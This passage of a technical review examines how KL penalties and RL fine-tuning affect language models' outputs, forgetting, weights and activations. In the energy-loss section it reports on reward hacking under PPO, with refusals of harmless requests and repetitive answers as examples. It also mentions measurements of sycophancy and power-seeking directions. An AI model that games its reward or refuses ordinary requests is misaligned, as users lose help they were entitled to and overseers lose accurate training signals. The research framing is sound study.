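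*R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the R1 test on science questions with the original code, changing only the company that hosted the model. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30. Originally, 29.4% of responses scored above 7; in the repeat, none scored above 5. Since the model was nominally the same, much of the garbled text probably came from the way the first host ran it rather than from DeepSeek's training.

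## Comparisons before and after training: changed tokens and lost skills

KL and similar divergences can also measure how much a trained model differs from the model it started as. Researchers have used them to find which tokens training changes and which skills it damages, often in models trained without a KL penalty.

### Which tokens change

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-32B with two RLVR models trained from it. One was trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty and a loose upper clip, and the other, SimpleRL, with GRPO and tighter limits. Each trained model answered every AIME 2024 problem 32 times. At every position in these answers, Meng and colleagues measured the JS divergence between the base and trained models' next-token probabilities. They chose JS over KL because it is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, so a few extreme tokens can't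 dominate an average. If the probabilities of two possible tokens change from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2), the JS divergence is 0.05. If they change to (0.9, 0.1), it is 0.10, which is the threshold Meng and colleagues used for a large change.

The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. These figures use only the most probable tokens that together make up 70% of each distribution, which hides some changes. For example, if one model gives a token 71% and the other gives it 99%, the measured divergence is zero. However, the pattern was the same with the full distributions on AIME 2025. DAPO has no KL penalty, so reinforcement learning evidently leaves most next-token distributions almost unchanged even without one. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model on 42,000 reasoning examples changed many more positions.

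The DAPO and SimpleRL recipes differ in several ways, so the gap between them does not isolate the effect of a penalty. Meng and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DAPO twice, varying only the upper clip. The tighter clip made the changes sparser, although neither run had a penalty.

The changed positions often held common function words, reasoning terms or fragments of equations, while digits and operators mostly stayed the same. Whether a position changed depended more on context than on the word itself. "The" was among the most frequent tokens at changed positions, yet the models' predictions matched at most of its occurrences. Changes were largest near the start of a response and rose again slightly near the end. They were seldom novel, since at positions with a large change, over 80% of the DAPO model's first choices were already among the base model's top three,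 and only about 5% had a base probability below 0.01.

These results partly support the idea behind the certainty-weighted penalty in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, that a few uncertain tokens determine the outcome. SimpleRL mostly changed predictions that were uncertain in the base model. But DAPO, the more accurate of the two, also changed confident predictions, where the weighting does not relax the penalty.

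### Swapping tokens between models

To test whether the changed tokens cause the improvement, Meng and colleagues had the base model write a response, except that the trained model chose the token wherever the JS divergence exceeded a threshold. They also ran the reverse test, in which the trained model wrote the response and the base model chose the tokens at those positions. The table gives results for AIME 2024. The counts exclude swaps where both models would have written the same token.

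| Trained model | Who writes | Tokens swapped per response | Share of tokens | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Base | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Trained | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Trained | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Random swaps barely raised accuracy. The base model's substitutes usually looked reasonable where they stood, yet they led the rest of the solution astray.

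Some recovery was bound to happen, because letting the trained model choose the token wherever the two models differ makes the mixture almost the same as the trained model. The small number of swaps needed is more informative. The base model could not make these improvements alone, because the procedure needs the trained model both to find the positions and to choose the tokens.

Changes at a few dozen tokens can still add up to a noticeable KL. If the probabilities at each of the 38 tokens moved from an even split between two options to 0.9 and 0.1, each token would contribute 0.37 nats, for a total of 14 nats. The penalty, computed from the exact KL, would be 0.56 at β = 0.04, which is more than half the reward for a correct answer, but only 0.014 at β = 0.001.

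### Correct answers gained and lost

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared the questions a model could solve before and after RLVR. They sampled up to 8,192 answers per mathematics question, and usually 1,024 or 2,048 per question in other subjects. They counted a question as solved if at least one answer passed the checker.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
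|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

After training, every model could solve fewer questions than before, although accuracy on a single attempt generally rose. ProRL, which used a weak KL penalty and reference resets, could no longer solve between 6% and 7% of the questions its base model could solve. For Skywork-OR1, whose developers dropped the penalty, the figure was about 3%. The penalty clearly didn't prevent losses in ProRL, but the models differ in size and training, so this comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused them.

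The base model could already occasionally solve many of the logic puzzles on which ProRL made large gains. On a hard graph-colouring task, accuracy on one attempt was 12% for the base model and 96% for ProRL, but the base model solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, accuracy on one attempt was 4% for the base model and 28% for ProRL, but within 1,024 attempts the base model solved 40% of problems and ProRL solved 30%.

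A model can lose more skills as training continues. Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through a DAPO run, sampling 256 answers per question. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the model had gained 13 questions and lost 22 by step 30. By step 300, it had gained 5 and lost 61.

They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with SFT and with DAPO on the same dataset. DAPO had a net loss on four of six benchmarks and SFT on none. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, DAPO scored 41% and SFT 36% with one attempt, but with 256 attempts SFT scored 67% and DAPO 55%.

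A KL penalty can keep token-level entropy high, as ProRL reported, without preserving a variety of answers. ProRL's average entropy per token rose from 0.44 to 0.52 nats, while the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. Part of that fall came from the model answering correctly more often.

### How sampling limits affect the counts

"Lost" here means that the sample contained no correct answer. After 8,192 failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.037%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. Suppose training cuts a question's success rate from 0.05% to 0.01%. In 8,192 attempts, the base model would almost certainly solve it at least once, but the trained model would have a 44% chance of failing every time. The question would then count as lost, although the trained model can still solve it.

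However, chance alone can't explain why there were 175 losses and only 48 gains. If training had left every success rate unchanged, gains and losses would have been about equally common. The losses therefore reflect real falls in success rates, even if few of those rates fell to zero.

Checker errors are harder to rule out. Wu and colleagues note that most benchmarks check only the final answer, so even rare false acceptances matter at these sample sizes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would be right about eight times in 8,192 attempts. Lucky guesses probably favour the base models, whose answers are more spread out, and so exaggerate the losses.

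### Forgetting and KL on the new task

Training can also damage skills unrelated to the task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they trained many models with SFT and with reinforcement learning, varying settings such as the learning rate. The reinforcement learning used a binary reward for success and no KL penalty. They tested the language models on common sense, general knowledge, instruction following and code. At similar accuracy on the new task, the reinforcement-learning models kept nearly all their earlier performance, while the SFT models lost much more.

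To find out why, they used an image classifier small enough to train hundreds of times. It first learned to label both clothing and handwritten digits, and then trained further on the digits alone. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 4. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

On the digit task, SFT and reinforcement learning fell on the same curve when forgetting was plotted against KL(base || trained). A quadratic fit had an R² of 0.96, meaning that KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Reverse KL did almost as well on this task, with an R² of 0.93, while no measure of weight or activation change exceeded 0.58. In the language models, the R² for KL(base || trained) was 0.71.

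The most persuasive test changed the target of SFT. Suppose any even digit counts as a correct answer for a picture of a 4, and the base model gives each even digit 19% and the odd digits 5% in total. The closest error-free distribution gives each even digit 20%, at a reverse KL of ln(1/0.95), or 0.05 nats. Always answering 0 is equally accurate but has a reverse KL of ln(1/0.19), or 1.66 nats. SFT on labels from the closest distribution forgot less than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's results. The model's final predictions therefore seem to matter more than the algorithm used to train it.

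### Why on-policy training stays close

Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning trains on the model's own samples and lowers the probability of wrong answers. To separate the effects of these differences, Shenfeld and colleagues tested two more methods on the chemistry task. One trained only on the model's own correct answers and behaved like GRPO. The other trained on fixed right and wrong answers from outside sources and behaved like SFT. Training on the model's current samples is therefore the more likely cause of the small KL.

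Their theory describes each update as two steps. The first removes wrong answers from the policy's distribution and rescales the rest, which gives the closest distribution that is always right. The second fits the policy to that distribution. Repeating these steps leads to the correct policy nearest the starting point, which is also the policy that the penalised objective approaches as β goes to zero. But the proof assumes that each fit is exact or nearly exact, and that the policies belong to a family of distributions that neural networks don't generally form, so real training may end further from the starting point.

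*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same tendency with bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. If the policy has a separate peak for each, minimising reverse KL moves the new peak and leaves the old one largely intact, though forgetting appears when the new target is far away. If the policy has only one peak, reverse KL causes slightly more forgetting than forward KL.

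Something similar may explain a result in Kumar, Zhang and colleagues' *CFA* (2026). They used the same kinds of images as Shenfeld and colleagues, but trained their classifier only on clothing before training it on digits with GRPO. Its accuracy on clothing fell from 88.7% to 16.7%.

### A weaker correlation in language models

Chen and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown puzzles, and measured the average drop in accuracy on other tasks. SFT used answers from a larger model. Self-SFT used the starting model's own correct answers. GRPO had a KL penalty with β = 0.05. Each cell gives KL(base || trained) on the new task, then the drop in percentage points:

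| New task | Model | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Llama 1B | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
| IFEval | Qwen 1.5B | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 | 1.5; 0.6 |
| MMLU | Llama 1B | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
| MMLU | Qwen 1.5B | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
| Countdown | Llama 1B | 796.7; 25.3 | 1,254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Countdown | Qwen 1.5B | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

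GRPO has the lowest KL and the smallest drop in every row. But between the two kinds of SFT, the one with the higher KL forgot more only on IFEval. The overall correlation was 0.52, or an R² of about 0.27 for a straight line. Pooling tasks whose KL values differ by a factor of hundreds probably weakens the fit, and each KL estimate came from only 100 examples.

The Self-SFT results also complicate the account in *RL's Razor*. Keeping only the starting model's correct answers should give roughly the error-free distribution closest to that model, yet training on them caused severe forgetting. On MMLU, the Llama model moved almost ten times as far as it did under GRPO. This is probably because the data contained at most five answers per question, and repeated training on a small fixed sample can move a model well past the intended distribution. When Chen and colleagues generated new answers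 at the start of each epoch, SFT caused little or no forgetting.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between KL and forgetting on one dataset, but on another the correlation was often negative. The paper had only six runs for each combination of model and task, so neither result is strong evidence.

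### Why the correlation does not show that a penalty helps

Chen and colleagues repeated their GRPO runs without the KL penalty (β = 0). The balance between learning and forgetting was similar with and without the penalty, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. In most cases GRPO caused very little forgetting, so there was little for a penalty to prevent. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost 3.4 points on other tasks after training on IFEval, but lost nothing after training on MMLU or Countdown.

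In the correlation studies, KL varied because researchers changed the method, the data or the learning rate. A high learning rate can increase both KL and forgetting, so lowering KL in another way might not reduce forgetting. The experiment with the closest error-free labels is better evidence that KL matters, but it varied the labels rather than a KL penalty.

Another problem is that the penalty applies only to prompts from the new task, while forgetting happens on other prompts. Across ordinary runs, changes in answers to the two sets of prompts may rise together because the same weights produce both. A penalty can remove this correlation by holding answers to the training prompts steady while answers to other prompts continue to change.

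Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, make this argument formally. They prove that if rewards on an old task range from 0 to 1, its average reward can change by at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi)}$$

where the KL covers whole responses to prompts from the old task. A KL of 0.02 nats there limits the loss to 10 percentage points. The same KL on the new task guarantees nothing about the old one. When they trained models that handle images and text on a series of recent tasks, GRPO's penalty failed to reduce forgetting and slowed learning. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) accordingly measures KL on the tasks the model is supposed to retain.

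Average scores can hide such damage. Kumar and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models on one task at a time and found that scores on an object-counting benchmark fell by up to 67% relative to the base model. The overall average stayed flat because science and reasoning scores rose. Training with GRPO and a KL penalty still lowered the score on some benchmark by at least 36%.

Their remedy penalises changes on different inputs, which are sequences of random tokens. It records the base model's predictions on these sequences before training and penalises departures from them during training. With this method, the worst loss on any benchmark was between 0.1% and 9.1%. The method also replaces KL with a distance that treats tokens with similar meanings as close, so the choice of inputs may not account for the whole improvement. But the result shows that a penalty toward the base model can prevent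 much of the forgetting if it covers suitable inputs. InstructGPT's extra training on ordinary pretraining text was based on similar reasoning.

According to Kumar and colleagues' theory, random inputs protect skills that are far from the new task, but protecting closely related skills requires real examples. Real examples would probably also be needed to preserve rare correct answers on the training task, like those that Wu and colleagues found missing.

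## Measurements of weights and activations

A KL penalty constrains a model's outputs, not its weights or its activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model runs). It therefore affects internal computation only indirectly, and the effect can be weak because very different weights can give the same outputs. For example, a network that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3 has different weights from one that multiplies by 6 and then by 1, but a penalty on outputs is the same for both.

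Language models have the same freedom. In each attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, a matrix called V prepares the information and a matrix called O writes the result back. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, rotated the output of V by a matrix $R$ and applied the matching rotation to O. If $C$ is what originally passes between the two, the layer's new output is

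$$C R R^\top W_O^\top = C\, W_O^\top$$

The rotations cancel, so the layer computes exactly what it did before, although the numbers in both matrices have changed.

In ordinary training, the policy starts with the reference model's weights and updates them in small steps, so a policy with similar outputs will often have similar weights too. Only measurements can show whether the KL penalty keeps the weights closer than they would be without it.

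### Sparsity, singular values and principal directions

Update sparsity is the share of a model's stored weights that training leaves unchanged. If $n$ is the number of weights, it equals

$$1 - \frac{\text{number of weights that changed}}{n}$$

It says nothing about how a change affects what a matrix does. For that, researchers break the matrix into pairs of input and output directions. Each pair has a singular value, which is the factor by which the matrix stretches an input along that direction. The principal directions are the ones with the largest singular values. For example, the matrix

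$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 3) and the input (1, −1) into (1, −1). Its singular values are 3 and 1, and its principal direction is (1, 1). Here is what three small updates do to it:

| Update | Sparsity | New singular values | Rotation of principal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.05 to every entry | 0% | 3.10 and 1.00 | 0° |
| Add 0.05 on the diagonal, subtract 0.05 elsewhere | 0% | 3.00 and 1.10 | 0° |
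| Add 0.1 to the bottom-right entry | 75% | 3.05 and 1.05 | 1.4° |

The update in the middle row changes every entry but does not change the principal direction or its singular value. The update to a single entry is much sparser, yet it changes both. Whether an update is sparse therefore does not determine whether it avoids the principal directions.

An update also has a rank, the number of independent directions it affects. An update that adds 0.1 to both diagonal entries of $W$ changes only half of the entries but has the highest possible rank, 2.

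### Sparsity with and without the penalty

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of published models before and after reinforcement learning. They count preference methods such as DPO as reinforcement learning. It left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps. SFT left only 6–15% unchanged.

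Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with GRPO had a sparsity of 69.8% with the KL penalty and 68.8% without it. This is a single pair of runs, and the paper does not make clear whether the run without the penalty also lacked gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update. In a separate test with DPO, two random seeds both gave 63.3%, so the one-point difference may be real, but it is tiny compared with the gap between reinforcement learning and SFT.

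Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training data that resembles what the policy already writes, since learning from such text requires little change. Their measurements can be arranged to compare this explanation with the penalty:

| Training | Data close to the policy? | Pull toward a reference? | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with KL penalty | Yes | Yes | 69.8% |
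| GRPO without it | Yes | No | 68.8% |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | Yes | No | about 90% |
| DPO after SFT on similar data | Yes | Yes | 81.4% |
| DPO without that SFT | No | Yes | about 7% |
| SFT on outside data | No | No | 6–15% |

DPO on unfamiliar data changed about 93% of the weights, even though its loss includes a pull toward the reference model. SFT on the model's own answers changed about 10% without any such pull. The rows involve different models, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but the sparsity of the weight changes clearly varied with the data and not with the penalty.

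Training the weights that end up unchanged also seems to matter little for the result. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs while freezing every weight that had ended up unchanged the first time. With DPO, 94.0% of the final weights matched those from full training, and with PRIME, an on-policy algorithm, 90.5% did. Accuracy was at least as good as with full training. In the PRIME run, it was 72.2% on MATH500, compared with 69.8% for full training. The procedure needs a full training run first to identify which weights to freeze.

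The updates were sparse but had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR*, a forum post, doubts that this means much. The doubt is reasonable because exact rank counts every direction of change, however small the change. For example, an update of 1 along one direction and 0.001 along another has rank 2. The post also cites work that found RLVR updates to lie almost entirely along a single direction, which can be true even of an update with nearly full rank.

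### What counts as unchanged

Sparsity figures can depend heavily on the tolerance researchers use to decide whether a weight has changed. Mukherjee and colleagues treated weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, so a weight that doubled from 0.000001 to 0.000002 would count as unchanged. With a tolerance a thousand times smaller, the sparsity of one PPO-trained model fell from 80.8% to 52.5%, while that of DeepSeek's GRPO-trained mathematics model hardly changed.

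Zhu and colleagues instead counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored value was identical. They found a sparsity of 36–92% after RLVR and 0.6–18.8% after SFT. Some of their comparisons were:

| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT | 0.6% |
| The resulting SFT model | GRPO | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | DAPO, no KL penalty | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT | 18.8% |
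| Qwen3-14B-Base | GRPO | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL, weak penalty and resets | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GRPO | 91.7% |

ProRL kept a KL penalty, yet more weights changed in its two versions than in any other RLVR model in the comparison. Those versions were also trained for longer and on more varied data, so the penalty is unlikely to be the reason for the larger change.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, went back to the fixed tolerance of 0.00001 and measured two of the same models as Zhu and colleagues. They found sparsities of 77.4% for DeepScaleR and 70.3% for DeepCoder, while Zhu and colleagues found 53.8% and 45.5%, respectively. Sparsity figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare. *Sparsity Curse* also lists an SFT model with a sparsity of 60.4%, so SFT doesn't always produce dense updates.

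The number format also affects which stored weights change. Most developers store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values differ by 0.4% to 0.8%. A weight near 0.6 has to move by about 0.002 before its stored value changes, while a weight near 0.02 needs to move by only 0.00006. Zhu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001, and their optimiser moves a weight by roughly that much per update. After 1,200 updates in the same direction, a weight has moved by about 0.0012, enough to change the stored value of the smaller weight but not the larger one.

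When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. They also note that most of it disappeared when Shenfeld and colleagues stored the weights in 32 bits. Many weights that seemed unchanged had therefore moved by amounts too small to show. This conflicts with Mukherjee and colleagues' view that most of the weights in their PRIME run were never updated.

It also suggests that the gap between SFT and reinforcement learning comes partly from the difference in their usual learning rates. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), for example, used a learning rate 40 times higher for SFT than for PPO. A fair comparison of sparsity would match the learning rates, or at least the total size of the updates.

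### A theory in three parts

Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern of RLVR updates with a theory in three parts, which they call the KL anchor, model geometry and precision.

The KL anchor is a limit on how far one update can move the policy. They describe the update as fitting the network to a target distribution $\tilde{q}$, in which high-reward responses have become somewhat more likely. If the target is close to the current policy $\pi$, the new policy satisfies

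$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{new}} \,\|\, \pi) \le (1 + o(1))\, \mathrm{KL}(\tilde{q} \,\|\, \pi)$$

where $o(1)$ is an error that vanishes as the target approaches the current policy. Suppose the policy gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and the target is (0.52, 0.48). The update can then move the policy by at most about 0.0008 nats. SFT has no such guarantee, because its target comes from outside and may be far away.

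They argue that ratio clipping still imposes a limit of this kind at β = 0. If every token's probability ratio stays between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, the KL per token is at most of order ε². But clipping doesn't enforce this range, and the bound is very loose. At ε = 0.2, it allows about 0.02 nats per token in a single update, or 20 nats for a 1,000-token response. In one of their runs without a KL penalty, the policy was only about 0.01 nats per token from the base model after 300 steps. The small learning rate probably does more than clipping to keep each update small.

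Next, they turn the limit on KL into a limit on weight change. For a small change Δ in the weights, the KL between the old and new policies is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top F \Delta$, where $F$, the Fisher information, measures how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the weights. If the KL of the step is at most $K$, then

$$\lVert \Delta \rVert \le \sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}$$

approximately, where μ is the lowest sensitivity among the directions the update uses. With $K$ = 0.0002 and a sensitivity of 1, the weights can move by at most 0.02. With a sensitivity of 0.0001, they can move by 2. A limit on KL therefore restricts weights tightly where they affect the output and hardly at all where they don't. The same formula applies to a penalty toward a fixed reference, as long as the policy stays close to it.

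The theory's account of where the updates go, called model geometry, starts from standard results about matrices. An update can change each singular value by no more than the update's largest singular value, and if the gap between the matrix's singular values is wide, it can rotate the principal directions only slightly. In the example above, adding 0.1 to one entry changed each singular value by 0.05 and rotated the directions by 1.4°, within the theorem's limit of 2.9°. These results hold for any small update, including one from SFT with a small enough learning rate. They imply that small updates preserve a matrix's structure, but not that reinforcement learning steers updates away from the principal directions. That stronger claim rests on measurements and on the argument that a step with limited KL favours directions in which the output changes slowly.

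Precision is the rounding effect described earlier. Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding can't fully explain why some weights appear unchanged, because their training software adds up updates in a more precise format, so small changes in a consistent direction accumulate and eventually show. In their view, the weights that appear unchanged are those that training has little tendency to move.

### The KL anchor is not the KL penalty

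The "KL anchor" compares each new policy with the one just before it, while the KL penalty compares it with a fixed reference model. The two are easily confused. *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR* says in a footnote that Zhu and colleagues attribute their results largely to the KL penalty, and that other papers disagree. But Zhu and colleagues used DAPO without a penalty in their own training runs, so that the penalty wouldn't obscure how the weights change.

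Most of the apparent conflict with Mukherjee and colleagues then disappears. One group found that removing the penalty hardly changes sparsity, and the other found sparse updates in runs that never had a penalty. Both give a similar explanation, that a policy learning from its own samples changes little at each step. They still disagree about whether most weights receive no update or only a very small one.

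The anchor also doesn't limit the total distance from the starting model. In a DAPO run without a penalty, the KL from the base model rose steadily throughout training. The penalty could therefore affect the weights more in long runs than in the short ones that researchers have compared.

### Spectra and the rotation experiment

Zhu and colleagues measured how much training rotated the principal directions and changed the singular values. They examined an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning, a 1.5-billion-parameter model after a long RLVR run, and two 14-billion-parameter models, one trained with SFT and one with reinforcement learning, that reached similar mathematics scores. Reinforcement learning barely changed the singular values and rotated the principal directions only slightly, while SFT changed both much more. *Some Interesting Papers on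 RLVR* puts the rotation at roughly 5° for reinforcement learning and 50° for SFT.

They found the same pattern in models trained with reinforcement learning to use tools, and in two Llama models trained on human preferences with DPO and SimPO. Only DPO regularises the model toward a reference model, so finding the pattern with both methods is further evidence that it doesn't depend on such regularisation.

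To study individual weights, the researchers rebuilt each matrix from its principal directions alone and called the largest entries of the result "principal weights". RLVR changed these less often than chance would predict and changed small weights more often. This finding is less persuasive than the spectral one, because principal weights tend to be large, and large weights need bigger changes before their stored values differ. Rounding would therefore produce some of the pattern even if training updated all weights alike.

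Freezing part of the network gives a better test. Zhu and colleagues trained only the half of the weights with the highest principal scores, then only the other half. After 320 steps, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 53.8% for the principal half, 55.4% for the other half and 57.4% for full training. After 500 steps, the figures were 55.4%, 56.9% and 58.6%, in the same order. Training the non-principal half gave higher accuracy both times, as predicted, but only by about 1.5 points.

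One experiment tested whether the original weights determine where updates land by altering two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the model computes. It rotated V and O in both layers and also shuffled the attention heads (blocks of the attention matrices that work in parallel) in one of them. After training, the overlap between the locations of updates in the altered model and those in an unaltered model was at chance level in the two altered layers but remained high in the rest.

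Zhu and colleagues call this strong causal evidence that the geometry of the pretrained weights steers the updates. The experiment does rule out updates occurring in the same positions whatever the weights are. But if a head moves from the third slot to the seventh, its updates should move with it under almost any theory, and a comparison by position would show little overlap. A rotation similarly spreads an unchanged pattern of learning over different entries. The experiment therefore doesn't show that sensitivity to the output, the property central to the theory, steers the updates.

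### Similar places, different changes

Separate training runs from the same model tend to change the same weights. Zhu and colleagues compared five RLVR runs with different data and algorithms. In each type of matrix in one layer, 55% to 60% of the weights changed by either of two runs were changed by both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. The changed weights formed stripes along certain rows and columns. These stripes appeared early in training and became denser.

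*Sparsity Curse* compared two RLVR models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, and two trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model. Within each pair, the weight updates in nearly every layer were almost orthogonal, meaning that their directions were almost unrelated. All four models learned mathematics, so quite different weight changes can produce similar skills.

Wu, Li and colleagues averaged the weights of two 7-billion-parameter RLVR models, and the resulting model scored lower on school mathematics than the average of the two original models' scores. When they averaged two SFT models, the result scored higher than the originals' average. Both original RLVR models were close to their starting points. A policy can therefore stay close to its starting point even though the details of its solution are specific to one run. None of these comparisons varied the KL penalty.

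### Energy loss in RLHF

The evidence on activations is more limited. None of the studies reviewed here trains one model by reinforcement learning with several values of β and then compares the resulting activations or circuits (groups of components that together carry out a particular computation). The runs by Golechha and colleagues on unfaithful reasoning would be good candidates for this comparison.

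Miao and colleagues had suitable runs but reported only part of what would be needed. They measured what they call energy loss in a model's final layer. The energy of an activation is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and the energy loss is the input's energy minus the output's:

$$\Delta E(x) = \lVert h^{\text{in}}(x) \rVert_1 - \lVert h^{\text{out}}(x) \rVert_1$$

If a layer receives (3, −2) and produces (1, −1), its energy loss is 5 − 2 = 3. The energy loss for a whole response is the average over its tokens.

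They trained four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on dialogue and summaries, using PPO without a KL penalty. Energy loss in the final layer rose during training in every case, mostly because the layer's output shrank. The rise was larger for responses that GPT-4 judged to be reward hacking, such as refusals of harmless requests or very repetitive answers, than for normal responses. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4 on 97.5% of 200 sampled dialogue responses. Earlier layers showed no consistent pattern.

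Miao and colleagues observed a link between energy loss and hacking, but their theoretical explanation for it is weak. They derive an upper limit on how much a response can depend on its prompt, and argue that rising energy loss lowers this limit. However, their formula subtracts the average energy loss before squaring, so the limit depends only on how much energy loss varies between prompts. If energy loss rose by the same amount for every prompt, the limit would stay the same. The proof also assumes that a probability density can't exceed 1, which is false for the infinitely concentrated density it uses.

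They used it to design a different penalty, which subtracts from the reward in proportion to

$$\left| \Delta E^{\text{SFT}}(x) - \Delta E^{\text{RLHF}}(x) \right|$$

This method also ties the policy to a frozen model, but it uses a single number from the activations instead of the output probabilities. On general instructions, GPT-4 preferred the Llama 3 model trained this way in 51% of comparisons and the one trained with a KL penalty in 20%. The KL penalty prevented the late decline seen with plain PPO, but it also limited the gains.

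For that comparison, they trained models with β set to 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. The KL-penalised model did best at 0.01 on instructions and at 0.1 on summaries. They reported only the win rates for these runs, so it is unknown whether a KL penalty that prevents hacking also prevents the rise in energy loss.

### Probes and ablations

Rahman, Gurugubelli and colleagues, in *Probing the Origins of Reasoning Performance*, compared the activations of RL and SFT models on mathematics problems. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from a layer's activations whether the model's answer was correct. The probes tended to be more accurate on the RL models. The team then replaced each layer's output with its average value (mean ablation) to see how much the model relied on that layer. In RL models, deeper layers mattered increasingly more, while in SFT models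 the layers mattered about equally.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning fundamentally restructures how a model represents problems, while Zhu and colleagues measured small weight changes. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a difference between an RL model and an SFT model could arise from either one moving away from the starting model, and the spectral results suggest that SFT moves further.

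Any comparison of RL with SFT is weak evidence about the KL penalty. An RL model may keep its original structure because of its training data or learning rate, whether or not its developers used a penalty.

### Concept directions at different values of β

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, varied β while measuring activations, though in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics or programming and tested whether the training disturbed behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. Some SFT runs added a KL penalty toward the original model. SFT doesn't sample from the model, so the penalty applies to text from the training set.

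A concept such as refusal was measured by averaging the activations for each of two contrasting sets of examples. The line between the two averages gives a direction for the concept, and its length indicates how well the model separates the two sets. The length after training was divided by the length before, so a ratio below 1 means that the two averages moved closer together.

SFT shortened several of these distances, including the one for refusal, while RLVR mostly preserved them. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics, the ratio for refusal was 0.87 at β = 0.05 and 0.92 at higher values. The change is in the expected direction, but it is small and comes from one model and one task. Behaviour responded more clearly, with results pooled over two models and both tasks:

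| β in supervised fine-tuning | Average change in behaviour scores (percentage points) | Scores that clearly shifted, out of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 | 27 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 | 13 |

The penalty reduced improvements as well as damage. Across all four models, RLVR changed behaviour scores by an average of 1.53 points and SFT by 4.96. Elcock and colleagues describe RLVR as anchored by a KL penalty, but they varied β only in SFT, so their results don't show how much of RLVR's advantage comes from the penalty.

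The change in distance correlated with the change in behaviour for all seven concepts, with absolute correlations between 0.57 and 0.95. The correlation was negative for sycophancy and power-seeking, so a shorter distance doesn't always mean worse behaviour. During SFT, some behaviour scores, such as sycophancy, worsened early and then partly recovered, while the activations kept moving further from those of the original model.

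## Published training recipes: who uses the penalty and how

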